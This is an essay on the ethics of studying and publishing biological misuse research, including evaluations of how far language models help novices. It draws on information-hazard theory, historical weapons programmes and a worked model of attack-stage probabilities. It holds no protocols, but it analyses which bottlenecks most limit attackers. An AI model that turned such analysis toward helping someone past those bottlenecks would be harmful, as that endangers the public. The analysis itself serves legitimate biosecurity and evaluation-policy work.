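# Whether to study and publish worst-case misuse: open examination versus restraint over hazardous information

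## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Researchers who study how someone could misuse a technology to cause a catastrophe must decide whether to do the study and how much of it to publish. The work may show both defenders and attackers where defenses are weak. Life scientists have argued about this since at least 2001, when a group in Australia published a study of a mouse virus. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), some readers valued such work for helping people understand and treat disease, while others feared that publishing it openly could give terrorists a "roadmap".

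There is now a similar argument about large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and write answers to users' questions. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that in 2025 several companies released models with stronger safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out a risk is a weak finding. A stronger one would require a more searching test, and the testers would then have to decide what to say about it.

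This report uses a hypothetical study as a recurring example. Five university researchers want to know whether a commercial language model makes sensitive laboratory work easier for people with no training in it. They would recruit volunteers, give half of them the model and the other half only internet search, and set everyone the same harmless tasks, chosen because they require the same skills as dangerous ones. The team would learn something that governments and the model's developer would like to know, but also where beginners get stuck and whether the model gets them past that point. It could then publish everything, publish only a headline figure, tell the developer privately, or say nothing. Publishing even a finding that the model gave no help would carry some risk, because the write-up would have to explain which skills the team thought worth testing.

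Two real groups have done much the same and published their work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people to work in a laboratory for eight weeks with or without language models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, made a similar comparison on written and computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some of them.

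### Information hazards

Most of this debate uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, where the information may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The definition therefore covers the invented team's unpublished notes, because they could leak.

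Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by how the information travels. Four of his types bear on the team's problem, and a school exam can illustrate all of them. The answer key is a data hazard, because it gives a pupil the specific details that do the damage. An idea hazard is a general idea that can do harm without such details. For example, a pupil who hears only that the teacher reuses questions from earlier years may be able to work out the rest. Bostrom adds that merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it.

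Suppose now that the old papers have been on an open library shelf for years, but hardly anyone has looked at them. The head teacher then warns the whole school not to consult them. This creates an attention hazard, the risk that comes from pointing to an idea or fact as dangerous even though it is already public. The pupils could already have found the papers, but now they don't have to search. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to more serious cases. An adversary has countless ways to do harm, and defenders who publicly concentrate on their worst weakness narrow the choice for him. Finally, a template hazard arises from an example that others can copy, whether or not anybody puts it into words. An admired older pupil who never revises and still passes is a template for younger ones. Bostrom's own examples are a bad role model and a firm's working processes, which a competitor may imitate.

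Attention hazards are awkward for people who test AI models because the usual defence of publication, that the information is already public, does not address them. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI systems that act with some independence, openly acknowledges the problem. It omits one task prompt, argues that the remaining tasks cover capabilities already documented in public literature, and judges that the benefits of systematic safety testing outweigh the risk. The appeal to public literature is a good answer to the charge of releasing dangerous data, but a poor one to the charge of drawing attention, which by definition can apply to things that are already public. However, Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress a topic often backfire, since an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the topic is valuable.

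The term "information hazard" is narrower than everyday use suggests, because it covers only true information. A chatbot's false answer may do harm without being an information hazard. Convergence Analysis, a research group that wrote a guide to the term, stresses that it describes a risk, which may never lead to harm, and that the harm can be as small as having a film spoiled. When nobody has a specific reason to suspect a risk, the group prefers the term "potential information hazard", and it advises against applying the label to all of biology.

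More importantly, the definition leaves out benefits. Bostrom catalogued the ways information can cause harm and expressly declined to compare those harms with the good that information does. Calling the team's results an information hazard therefore means that they could cause harm, but it doesn't settle whether to publish them. Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard.

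Most of his examples concern knowledge that passes from one person or document to another, and language models don't fit that pattern well. A paper gives every reader the same text, and a reader who cannot follow a step must look for another paper or someone willing to explain it, whereas a model can answer follow-up questions. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, identified further properties that search engines lacked: a model can combine knowledge from many scattered sources, explain complex material in terms that a non-expert can use, and raise points that the user did not know to ask about. He left open whether the models of 2023 taught sensitive topics better than a search engine did. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes models that take seconds to write laboratory instructions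 suited to the reader's level of knowledge, a job that takes a human expert several hours. Users can also compare answers from different models, as the participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues were free to do. It may therefore be impossible to identify a particular sentence as the hazard, because every fact in a conversation can be public and the help can consist of choosing and arranging those facts for one person. The answers may also be wrong, and a beginner would have difficulty noticing.

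### Terms for testing a model

Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. In the United States the phrase first referred to work with civilian and military applications, especially nuclear physics, and it spread to the life sciences in the early 2000s. Almost all biology could be called dual-use, so a US government advisory board defined a smaller class, "dual use research of concern". According to the National Academies, this is research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health and safety, agriculture, the environment or materiel. The term describes research, whereas an information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading findings. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the US research organisation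 RAND that was not peer reviewed, combines the two ideas. It defines an "information hazard of concern" in nearly the same words as the official definition of research of concern.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) argues for such tests, starting from the observation that developers may unintentionally produce a model with dangerous skills and often fail to foresee what a new model can do. The methods range from automatically graded question sets to studies, like the invented team's, of what people achieve with access to a model.

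Any such test depends on a threat model, a statement of who might do harm, how, and with what resources. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for these evaluations, holds that which capabilities count as dangerous depends, by definition, on the threat model. The invented team's threat model might specify one person with little money, no laboratory training and no accomplices. If the threat were instead a state weapons programme, which can hire specialists, a study of beginners would measure the wrong thing.

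In this literature, a novice is a person without specialist training in the relevant laboratory science, but studies define the term differently. Zhang and colleagues counted people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments as novices, and drew one group from fields such as English and philosophy and another from technical fields. Hong and colleagues studied participants with minimal laboratory experience, half of whom came from biological sciences. These definitions include both a biology undergraduate who has rarely held a pipette and a philosophy graduate, and a model might help them to very different degrees.

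Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. Sandbrink distinguished several forms of it because he expected AI to affect them differently. A chatbot may remain largely unable to teach muscle memory, such as how to handle a pipette. It is better able to teach small adjustments that practitioners could describe but seldom record, and know-how that normally comes from several specialists working together. This is one reason a model's score on written questions may mislead. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions that accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict performance through a whole laboratory procedure. The invented team therefore wants to watch people at the bench, where it hopes to measure counterfactual uplift, the difference between what people can do with the model and what the same people could have done without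 it.

### Openness, restraint and selective disclosure

People who agree on all these terms still disagree about what the team should do. Some think it should run the study and publish unless someone can show a strong reason not to. This has long been the official presumption for basic science in the United States, where a 1985 presidential directive left research open unless the government classified it. Defenders of this view argue that secrecy hampers defensive work. One anonymous specialist in 80,000 Hours' *How can we manage infohazards in biosecurity?* reported that on entering the field it was hard even to define the problem, because colleagues would not articulate it, and thought that secrecy leads people to overestimate some risks and underestimate others. Publication also lets outsiders check the work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*,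 a brief from an industry body, grants that fuller reporting of tests builds public trust and lets other researchers replicate and compare them. Bostrom adds that norms of truthful reporting are fragile and that convenient exceptions may erode them.

The opposite default, restraint, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to investigate or publish, because a team can release a finding later but cannot take one back. On this view, uncertainty about the size of the danger favours caution, since underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating it. Funders and researchers can practise restraint without censorship by putting less effort into finding certain things out, though Bostrom notes that scholars, who tend to favour their own fields, may be poor judges of where to hold back. In a joint statement of the early 2000s, editors of leading life-science journals accepted that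 some information is too useful to terrorists to publish, though they admitted that no list or definition could capture it. They treated such cases as exceptions and remained committed to publishing research in enough detail for others to reproduce it. A general default of restraint goes much further and can deprive people of information they need. If every outside team declines to investigate, for example, a developer that "could not rule out" serious help to novices gets no outside evidence to resolve that uncertainty.

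Many groups that test AI models in biology now practise selective disclosure, which means they do the research and report the main findings but withhold the parts they judge hazardous. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, commits to giving readers enough detail to interpret its assessments while withholding hazardous material. The UK AI Security Institute publishes trends but not the details of its high-risk tasks. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of how AI systems handle biological requests that may be risky, contains 107 evaluations. Two paired examples are public and access to the rest is restricted, which the paper describes as accepted practice in biosecurity research. Acceptance doesn't show that the practice works, and it depends on someone's judgement about which details are hazardous. In an account from the National Academies, Diggans said that reviewers of a report by Microsoft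 and the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience had widely differing opinions on how to handle it, depending on their own tolerance of risk. He called for a shared vocabulary of information hazards so that people could at least argue about the same thing.

### The objection to a single scale

In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argued that arranging these positions on a line from openness to secrecy, with selective disclosure in between, misdescribes the problem. Biological information does not divide neatly into safe and dangerous parts, because much of it has both beneficial and harmful uses and most of it adds a little to what is already public. The degree of hazard also depends on who might use the information.

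How dangerous a piece of information is depends partly on who has it. Only a large, state-like actor could build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge of how to do it, whereas a single person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software. A hostile state may be able to do harm with a piece of biological information that a would-be terrorist lacks the money, equipment or tacit knowledge to use.

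Attackers also differ in what they can discover for themselves. If the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, defenders lose little by sharing a finding that is easy to make, since those attackers probably know it already or soon will. If they are numerous and unskilled, publishing the same finding is risky, because most of them might never have made it alone. The advice to publish whatever an expert could readily work out is therefore sound against skilled attackers but bad against unskilled ones. The invented team studies only people without expertise, so the second case applies to it.

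Lewis and colleagues therefore recommend disclosing information in whatever way gives responsible users the greatest advantage over malicious ones. That could mean verifying who reads the sensitive parts, an idea that testers of AI have since developed into tiered access, or publishing widely where defenders stand to gain more than attackers. The degree of openness still matters, since a paper on a public website reaches everybody, and Lewis and colleagues ask for more options between complete transparency and complete opacity. Their objection applies most strongly to choosing a degree of openness before considering who the readers will be. Their approach is also difficult to follow, because a team would need some idea of how many attackers there are, how skilled they are and what they already know before it could judge which way of publishing favours the defence.

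## Deciding whether to study a worst case at all

The invented team must decide whether to produce any results before it decides whether to publish them. Lewis and colleagues argue that researchers can often foresee that a project will generate hazardous information, and that they decide better before the work begins than when the paper is about to appear. By then most of the pressures favour release. Funders increasingly require scientists to make their data public, and universities seldom grant tenure for withheld papers. A public quarrel over a finished paper also draws attention to it and reveals to attackers which approaches the experts fear. Before the first volunteer arrives, the team can still drop the project with only a proposal written.

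### Reasons to begin

Governments spend money on biological threats whether or not anyone has studied them. Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, observed that the United States appropriated almost $30 billion within four years to counter expected bioterrorism, with virtually no analysis of the threat. Some of that money may have bought useful protection, but officials could hardly tell which part without an account of who might attack and how. Language model developers face a smaller version of the same problem. Safeguards that block a would-be attacker also block some legitimate biologists, and developers cannot judge whether that tradeoff is worthwhile unless they know how much the model would help an attacker. Lewis and colleagues generally treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, but they add that this uncertainty also makes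 research that clarifies the size of the hazard very valuable.

A study can also show that a threat is smaller than people feared. In 2013 a research group reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. Other laboratories later tested the organism that produces it and found that the toxin was less different from known types than reported, and that existing antitoxins did neutralise it.

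Investigation doesn't always correct a mistake, though. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials investigated closely whether Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, and they reached the wrong answer because they trusted defectors' false accounts. A study, including a test of a language model, can show that an alarm is false only if its design allows it to either confirm the danger or rule it out.

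The remaining argument for studying a worst case is that it can warn researchers who mean no harm. The Australian scientists whose mouse virus started the modern dispute were trying to control mice, not study weapons. Their modified virus unexpectedly killed vaccinated animals. The Australian government thought it was safer to publish, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what could happen. But a different group at the same institution argued that biologists could have predicted the result and that nobody should have attempted the experiment. If that group was right, someone could have written the warning from the existing literature, without making the virus. The need to warn people is therefore a good reason to examine a danger, but a weaker reason to demonstrate it by experiment.

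### Reasons to leave the question alone

A study of misuse may create knowledge that nobody had before. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which the hardest pieces to find are the most hazardous to reveal because they save an attacker the most work. The hardest piece may be an experimental result, a broadly useful innovation, or the tacit knowledge that a technique requires. They also warn about information that can substitute for something else an attacker lacks. The hypothetical team would be looking for exactly these things. A beginner who fails at the bench often doesn't know which step went wrong, but the team's records would show where 50 beginners failed and which of them got past the failure with the model's help.

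Those records could leak, and the people who hold them could misuse them. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who researched biological weapons for the US government. Defensive research trains some of the few people capable of an attack. The invented team would add little to this danger because its tasks would be harmless, but its notes would still explain which dangerous skills the tasks stood for.

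The final objection is that interest in a subject tells attackers where to look. It applies even to a team that never publishes, because grant summaries, job advertisements and calls for volunteers reveal what specialists are worried about. One anonymous expert told 80,000 Hours that the situation was comparable to the early 1940s, when the very possibility of an atomic bomb was one of the most closely guarded secrets. A team can reduce the other dangers by choosing a different design or restricting access to its data, but it cannot easily study a threat without showing that it takes the threat seriously. If attention alone were very dangerous, hardly any such study would be worth starting, so the historical evidence for this objection deserves a close look.

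### Japan and al-Qaeda

Lewis and colleagues offer two cases in which public concern about biological weapons encouraged somebody to seek them. The earlier case is Japan. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use in war of poison gas and, at Poland's insistence, of "bacteriological methods of warfare", according to The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025). Relying on a history by the weapons scholar Seth Carus, Lewis and colleagues say that Japan learned from this public repudiation that Western powers thought such weapons useful.

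The reasoning is usually attributed to Ishii Shiro, who led Unit 731, the Japanese army's biological warfare unit. Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program* relates that Ishii saw an opportunity in the ban, reasoning that a weapon the whole world was willing to outlaw might benefit a country that wanted to expand. This is an educational group's summary of his private beliefs, and it would need support from his own papers or from colleagues who heard him say it. According to the same account, he also argued that bacteria would cost less than conventional weapons, and he toured Europe from 1928 collecting research. Germany had already used biological agents covertly in the First World War, as the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2021) notes, so Ishii could have come across the idea without any treaty. The Protocol probably helped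 him make his case, but it is much harder to show that Japan would have had no programme without it.

Japan ran a large biological weapons programme in occupied Manchuria between 1937 and 1945, experimented on prisoners, and carried out substantial attacks on China. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes how American intelligence agents tracked Ishii down after the war and granted him immunity from prosecution for war crimes. The case is odd evidence about whether to study threats, because a prohibition drew Ishii's attention to these weapons. Those who favour restraint often want rules that single out dangerous work, and such rules can create an attention hazard of their own.

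In April 1999, Osama bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, sent a message to al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atif, shortly before the two men started a biological weapons project. Zawahiri wrote that, although these weapons were extremely dangerous, al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them", by saying again and again that they were simple to make from materials anyone could get. The journalist Alan Cullison found the message among Atif's files on a computer he bought in Kabul after the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) reproduces part of it.

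Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to flatter his enemies, so his message is strong evidence that public alarm influenced him. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. But there are other explanations for al-Qaeda's interest. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced its interest in weapons of mass destruction to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Pita and Gunaratna also report that the structure al-Qaeda adopted in the early 1990s already included a committee for such weapons, and that bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring them was a religious duty. The message may therefore explain why al-Qaeda turned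 to biological weapons, but not why it wanted weapons of mass destruction in the first place.

Milton Leitenberg, writing in the Los Angeles Times (2006), called official exaggeration "almost certainly the single major factor" in provoking terrorist groups' interest in biological weapons. He cited Zawahiri's message, which is good evidence about Zawahiri but can't show what motivated terrorist groups in general.

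Al-Qaeda's project achieved very little. It started with $2,000 to $4,000. Zawahiri's first microbiologist failed to obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax and complained about the shortage of money, and Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His replacement had only a bachelor's degree. The group had to abandon its Kandahar laboratory after the invasion of Afghanistan, and the Malaysian authorities arrested the replacement in December 2001. An official American commission later concluded that the work was more advanced than intelligence agencies had first estimated, but al-Qaeda never carried out a biological attack.

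Two cases can show that an attention hazard is real, but not how often it does harm. Lewis and colleagues chose them because a weapons programme followed. To estimate the rate, a historian would also have to count the public warnings that no attacker took up and the would-be attackers who gave up after learning how difficult the work was. Warnings about bioterrorism became far more prominent after 2001, but the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction found relatively little evidence that terrorists had taken an interest in biological agents. Neither programme was set off by a research study. Zawahiri was impressed by officials who said that the weapons were easy to make, and a competent threat analysis might well have said the opposite. Another expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours believes that frightening stories inspire attackers more than the facts do, and that describing the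 expense, the delays and the likelihood of arrest is a good way to discourage a lone attacker.

This reassurance is limited because al-Qaeda had the interest but lacked the specialists. If a language model could supply some of what a specialist knows, a group that became interested today might get further than Zawahiri did, and drawing that group's attention would do more harm. The invented team wants to find out whether models can do this, so it can't assume the answer when it estimates the harm of being noticed.

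### Whether strategy can be discussed without technique

One proposed compromise is to discuss openly which catastrophes are possible without explaining how to cause them. Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, defended this position in an online essay, and Gregory Lewis, the first author of the 2018 paper on information hazards, replied at length.

Turchin argued that defenders need a complete picture of the dangers, whereas an attacker needs technical knowledge of only one. Open discussion raises awareness and money, and it lets people in different fields compare risks that they would otherwise study separately. He thought that society overestimated the danger from asteroids because people discussed it so much, and underestimated biological dangers because they discussed them less. He expressed the value of a public statement as a difference:

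V = ΔI − ΔIH

Here ΔI is the rise in humanity's chance of survival because people are better prepared, and ΔIH is the rise in the chance of catastrophe because attackers learn something. Turchin expected ΔIH to be small in most cases. He thought so much dangerous biological information was already public that it would be difficult to make matters worse, and that experts had probably already thought of anything an outsider could come up with in a day. He still wanted technical details withheld, and he advised anyone with a worrying new idea to consult a respected scientist privately first.

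Lewis agreed that the benefits of discovering or disclosing something must outweigh the harm, but he disputed nearly every reason for thinking the harm is small. Like the 2018 paper, he argued that an idea familiar to experts may be new to an unskilled attacker. He also rejected the claim that the world is saturated with dangerous information, and could not fathom how anyone could be confident enough of this to base a strategy on it.

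His most damaging objection was to the distinction between strategy and technique. In some cases the general idea is most of the danger, because seeing that a technology could be misused is harder than carrying out the steps that follow. Turchin's rule would permit an essay saying that nobody is discussing the misuse of some technology and explaining why it would be so harmful. That essay may give away the crucial part without any technical detail.

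Lewis also thought that open discussion achieves little more than telling the right people. In biology, he argued, the academics, officials and organisations that can reduce a given risk are usually few and easy to identify. If private briefings would achieve nine-tenths of the extra preparedness in Turchin's formula (ΔI), a public statement would add only the last tenth, while creating all of the additional risk from informing everybody else. Lewis added that disclosure is irreversible, and he mentioned the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for an action to happen too often when any one of many people can take it alone.

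From this, Lewis concluded that professionals are better placed than outsiders to do such work. Professionals usually run the exercises in which people think like an attacker, and they have a concrete decision to inform, take great care over security, and seldom publish the results. An outsider who tries the same thing is less likely to know anyone who could fix the weakness he finds, and more likely to handle it badly. Lewis said he did almost no work of this kind himself. He preferred indirect questions, such as how systems for detecting disease outbreaks are likely to improve, to direct ones about how an attacker might evade them.

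Another participant objected that keeping quiet can be irreversible too. If someone had persuaded early programmers to avoid insecure languages, the world would not now depend on so much vulnerable code. The participant could not think of a similar case in biotechnology, but AI may provide one. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, it cannot recall the copies, so a study that would have supported caution before the release is much less useful a year later.

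Lewis is more convincing than Turchin on strategy and technique, since Turchin's rule depends on separating the two, which often can't be done. Lewis's claim that the relevant people are few and already known is weaker, especially for language models, where they include engineers at several companies and officials who may never have worked on biology. The requirement for professionals is best read as requiring what professionals usually have, which is a decision that the work will inform, a way to reach whoever will make it, and secure habits. A group of five university researchers could meet that requirement, though many such groups wouldn't.

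### What specialists say in private

The 80,000 Hours interviews suggest that people who work in biosecurity are no closer to agreement than Turchin and Lewis were. The organisation published 11 answers from policymakers, grantmakers and researchers. It chose people it considered trustworthy, so the answers show a range of opinion but not how common each view is among specialists. Most are about sharing information rather than producing it, but several experts said that worries about hazardous information affect which work they take on. One doesn't try to think of all the bad things that could happen, and doesn't consider that part of the job. Another was irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write a second one explaining exactly how to misuse it.

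Much of the disagreement is about how capable attackers are. One expert who favoured openness reasoned that an adversary able to exploit advances in biotechnology can already read the literature, while someone without those skills would struggle to use a new idea even if given one. This argument leaves out people with some skill but little imagination, who are the ones Lewis worries about. Another expert thought that the field underestimates attackers but also favoured discussion, concluding that specialists have to talk about the threat, provided they give away no recipes or very specific ideas.

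The experts also described problems with secrecy that outsiders can easily miss. Companies that make DNA to order have to judge whether an order is dangerous, but one expert said the government gives them only some of the sequences it is concerned about. Another said that a few people had used worries about hazardous information to gain a great deal of influence, and that where their reasoning could be checked, they made too many mistakes to deserve that trust. If only a small group may examine a threat model, its errors can last for years and misdirect funding.

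Both experts wanted to reach people who could fix weaknesses, but they disagreed about how often that required publicity. The one who favoured openness had examined the risks raised by the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and decided to publicise them because they were getting too little attention and policies to reduce them were available. This expert said that such weaknesses usually don't get fixed on their own. The one who invoked the atomic bomb would go public only when there was no other way to reach the intended audience. An expert in government could pass critical information to policymakers, but thought that academics had no similar route and needed one.

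### Mirror life and virus discovery

In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists chose to describe a worst case publicly, in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* and a technical report of about 300 pages. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. The scientists concluded that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread widely through people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create them unless compelling evidence showed the danger to be much smaller than it appeared.

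Some of the group had worked towards mirror cells, so the warning was partly directed at people like them. They spoke publicly because they thought there was still time to prevent the danger. Nobody could yet make a mirror bacterium, and they thought the ability was at least a decade away. Prevention also depended on funders and laboratories in many countries, which needed to know about the danger to avoid it, and the group wanted other scientists to check its reasoning. Researchers met in Paris and Manchester during 2025 and increasingly argued about which of the steps leading to a mirror cell they should give up. Some chemists want to protect work on mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines and are very far from a living cell. The publication therefore produced the discussion the group had asked for, but nobody will know for many years whether it also gave anyone the idea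 of doing harm.

DEEP VZN was a programme to find unknown animal viruses before they infected people. The US Agency for International Development announced it in 2021 with a budget of $125 million over five years. Washington State University, which led the work, expected to discover 8,000 to 12,000 viruses and then identify those most dangerous to humans. Supporters hoped that this would give health authorities a head start on surveillance and vaccines. Critics such as Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that a public list of viruses likely to cause a pandemic would also help anyone with the skill to make those viruses. Other critics feared that people would become infected while collecting or handling samples. The journalist David Willman reported in the *BMJ* in September 2023 that the agency had ended the programme. Because critics had raised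 accidents as well as misuse, the closure does not show that concern about hazardous information was the deciding reason.

The mirror-life group and the agency faced different risks and audiences, so their decisions can't be reduced to openness versus restraint. The warning about mirror life drew mainly on existing knowledge and asked people to stop before anyone had the dangerous capability. DEEP VZN would have produced new and specific data about viruses that already existed, and somebody might have misused the data long before a vaccine was ready. A modest number of laboratories and funders could act on the mirror-life warning at once, and most would give up little by doing so, while health authorities would have had to decide what to do about thousands of viruses, most of which would never infect anybody. Neither decision is easy to judge by its outcome. If a virus that DEEP VZN would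 have found causes a pandemic, people may reasonably ask whether they would have had a vaccine had the programme continued.

The hypothetical team falls somewhere between these cases. It would collect new data about what prevents beginners from succeeding, which anyone who obtained it could use immediately, but it would not create an organism or a list of viruses.

### What to settle before starting

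The team should first name a decision that the study's result could change. Lewis's rule was to have a clear objective before gathering hazardous information, and to distrust vague ones such as improving background knowledge. "Understanding the risk" is too vague, but "helping the developer decide whether to keep a safeguard that also blocks biology students" is specific enough to test. The team can write down what the developer would do if the volunteers with the model did much better than the others, and what it would do if they did no better. If the developer would keep the safeguard either way, this decision gives the team no reason to run the study, although a government considering rules for open-weight models might still need the answer.

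Somebody also has to be ready to act on the result. Before sharing anything sensitive, one of the anonymous experts asks whether sharing it is necessary to inspire action, and whether the recipient has the power to take that action and can be discreet. Before it recruits anyone, the invented team could ask the developer and a government office the same questions, as well as what evidence would persuade them. If neither is willing to receive the result, the team will end up with sensitive data and no obvious recipient except the public.

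Even then, a less hazardous study might be enough. The developer may already have an answer for an older model from the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. If so, the team need only find out whether newer models differ in some way that matters. The team could also follow Lewis's example and study a less direct question, such as how many legitimate users the safeguard turns away. If a new trial is necessary, the team can still choose tasks that reveal as little as possible about the dangerous work they represent. Lewis and colleagues advise judging a hazard by likely future conditions as well as present ones. This matters here because a record of where beginners get stuck may become more useful to an attacker as models improve.

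## Estimating counterfactual uplift

Suppose the invented team finds that volunteers with the language model complete more of the harmless tasks than volunteers with internet search. The developer still can't tell how much danger the model adds, because the trial covered one kind of person and only part of a long process. A fuller estimate has to take in everyone who might misuse the model, how far it would improve their chances, and how much harm they would do if they succeeded:

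ΔH = Σ (N × Δp × H)

Here ΔH is the added expected harm, and the sum runs over classes of actor, such as lone novices, trained biologists and state programmes. For each class, N is the number of people or groups who would make an attempt in a given period, Δp is the change in the chance that one of them succeeds, and H is the harm that a success would cause. Δp is the counterfactual uplift, and calculating it requires choosing a baseline, which is whatever the actor would otherwise have used.

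The classes matter because the risk depends on whom the tools help most, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* puts it. In an invented example, 1,000 novices and 20 trained biologists would attempt an attack, and any success would do the same harm. (The numbers in the examples below are also invented.) A model raises each novice's chance of success from 0.001 to 0.0018 and each biologist's from 0.10 to 0.15. The novices' chance rises by a larger proportion, 80% against 50%, but they account for only 0.8 extra successes and the biologists for 1. A study of novices alone would therefore miss more than half of the added harm.

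N and H may also change. A tool that makes an attack look easier could lead more people to try, and the analyst would then have to compare N × p with and without the tool. H could also rise. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduces a set of questions that test models for hazardous knowledge, argues that knowing about more dangerous threats can raise the expected damage even if other obstacles remain.

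*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* attempts such a calculation for models that would significantly help amateurs. It estimates that releasing them with open weights would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which nobody did so and closed models had good safeguards. Most of these deaths come from an added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay counts as about 30 million deaths. Since 0.1% of 30 million is only 30,000, the rest of the estimate must come from the amount by which the added chance exceeds 0.1% and from the possibility of deadlier pandemics. The author calls the figure quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many would-be bioterrorists are at least slightly competent.

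N is hard to find. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), key evidence about malicious actors and the technical obstacles they face remains confidential to prevent misuse. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* says that the people who understand the risks best mostly work in laboratories, government agencies and national security, and don't write about them in public. Advocacy and policy organisations fill the gap, and they have incentives to emphasise worst cases. Even a public estimate with a careful figure for Δp may therefore rely on a guess for N.

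### A worked example

An attacker has to get through every stage of a project, so the chance of success is itself a product of several chances. Suppose that a novice must pass three stages (planning, preparation and laboratory work) with chances of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01. If the stages are independent, the chance of passing all three is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. A model that raises the first chance to 0.9 multiplies the chance of success by 1.8. A model that instead raises the third chance to 0.03 multiplies it by 3, even though the novice still fails that stage 97 times in 100. A model that does both multiplies it by 5.4.

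The improvement in laboratory work matters more than the improvement in planning but is harder to detect. An evaluator would easily notice planning success rise from 0.5 to 0.9. In a test of laboratory work with 50 volunteers in each group, the evaluator would expect zero or one success without the model and one or two with it, a difference that could easily be attributed to chance. Testing the stages separately can also understate their combined effect. Help with planning alone adds 0.0008 to the chance of success and help with laboratory work alone adds 0.002, but help with both adds 0.0044, which is more than the sum of the separate gains.

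The arithmetic shows why Lewis and colleagues treat the hardest step as the most hazardous. Help with planning can at most double the novice's chance of passing that stage, from 0.5 to 1, whereas the chance of passing the third stage could rise a hundredfold. They also advise allowing for falling costs. If a cheaper technique raised the chance of passing the third stage to 0.1, the same help with planning from an unchanged model would add ten times as much to the chance of success, 0.008 instead of 0.0008.

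All this assumes that someone who passes one stage is no more likely than anyone else to pass the next, but people differ too much for that to be true. Imagine 100 would-be attackers, one of whom is a trained biologist who passes every stage, while the other 99 always fail the third. The average chances of passing each stage can still be 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01, but 1 in 100 succeeds, ten times the 1 in 1,000 we get by multiplying those averages. Help with planning adds nothing, because the biologist doesn't need it and the others still fail the third stage.

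The stages can also affect one another. *The WMDP Benchmark* points out that some kinds of knowledge help people work around a shortage of equipment or materials, so a model that seems to help only with planning may also improve a later stage. According to Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, practical difficulties arise at each of the many steps in biological work and interact, and scientists often describe such work as months of failed attempts. The example doesn't specify how many attempts the 0.01 chance covers. If it were the chance for each attempt, and attempts were independent, a person with time for 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A model that helped people recover from failures faster might then matter more than one that raised the chance of success on each attempt.

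### Whether words can replace practice

If the greatest danger lies in the hardest stage, it matters a great deal whether a language model can help there. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, doubts that it can. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), she drew on past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, to argue that collecting the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee success.

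Her later article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, applies this to AI. Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon designed at a Russian institute and produced at a plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan. The plant received detailed written procedures and samples, yet it took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only after some of the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took three more years of testing. The staff were professionals with state backing, and they had the kind of written instructions that people now fear a chatbot will supply.

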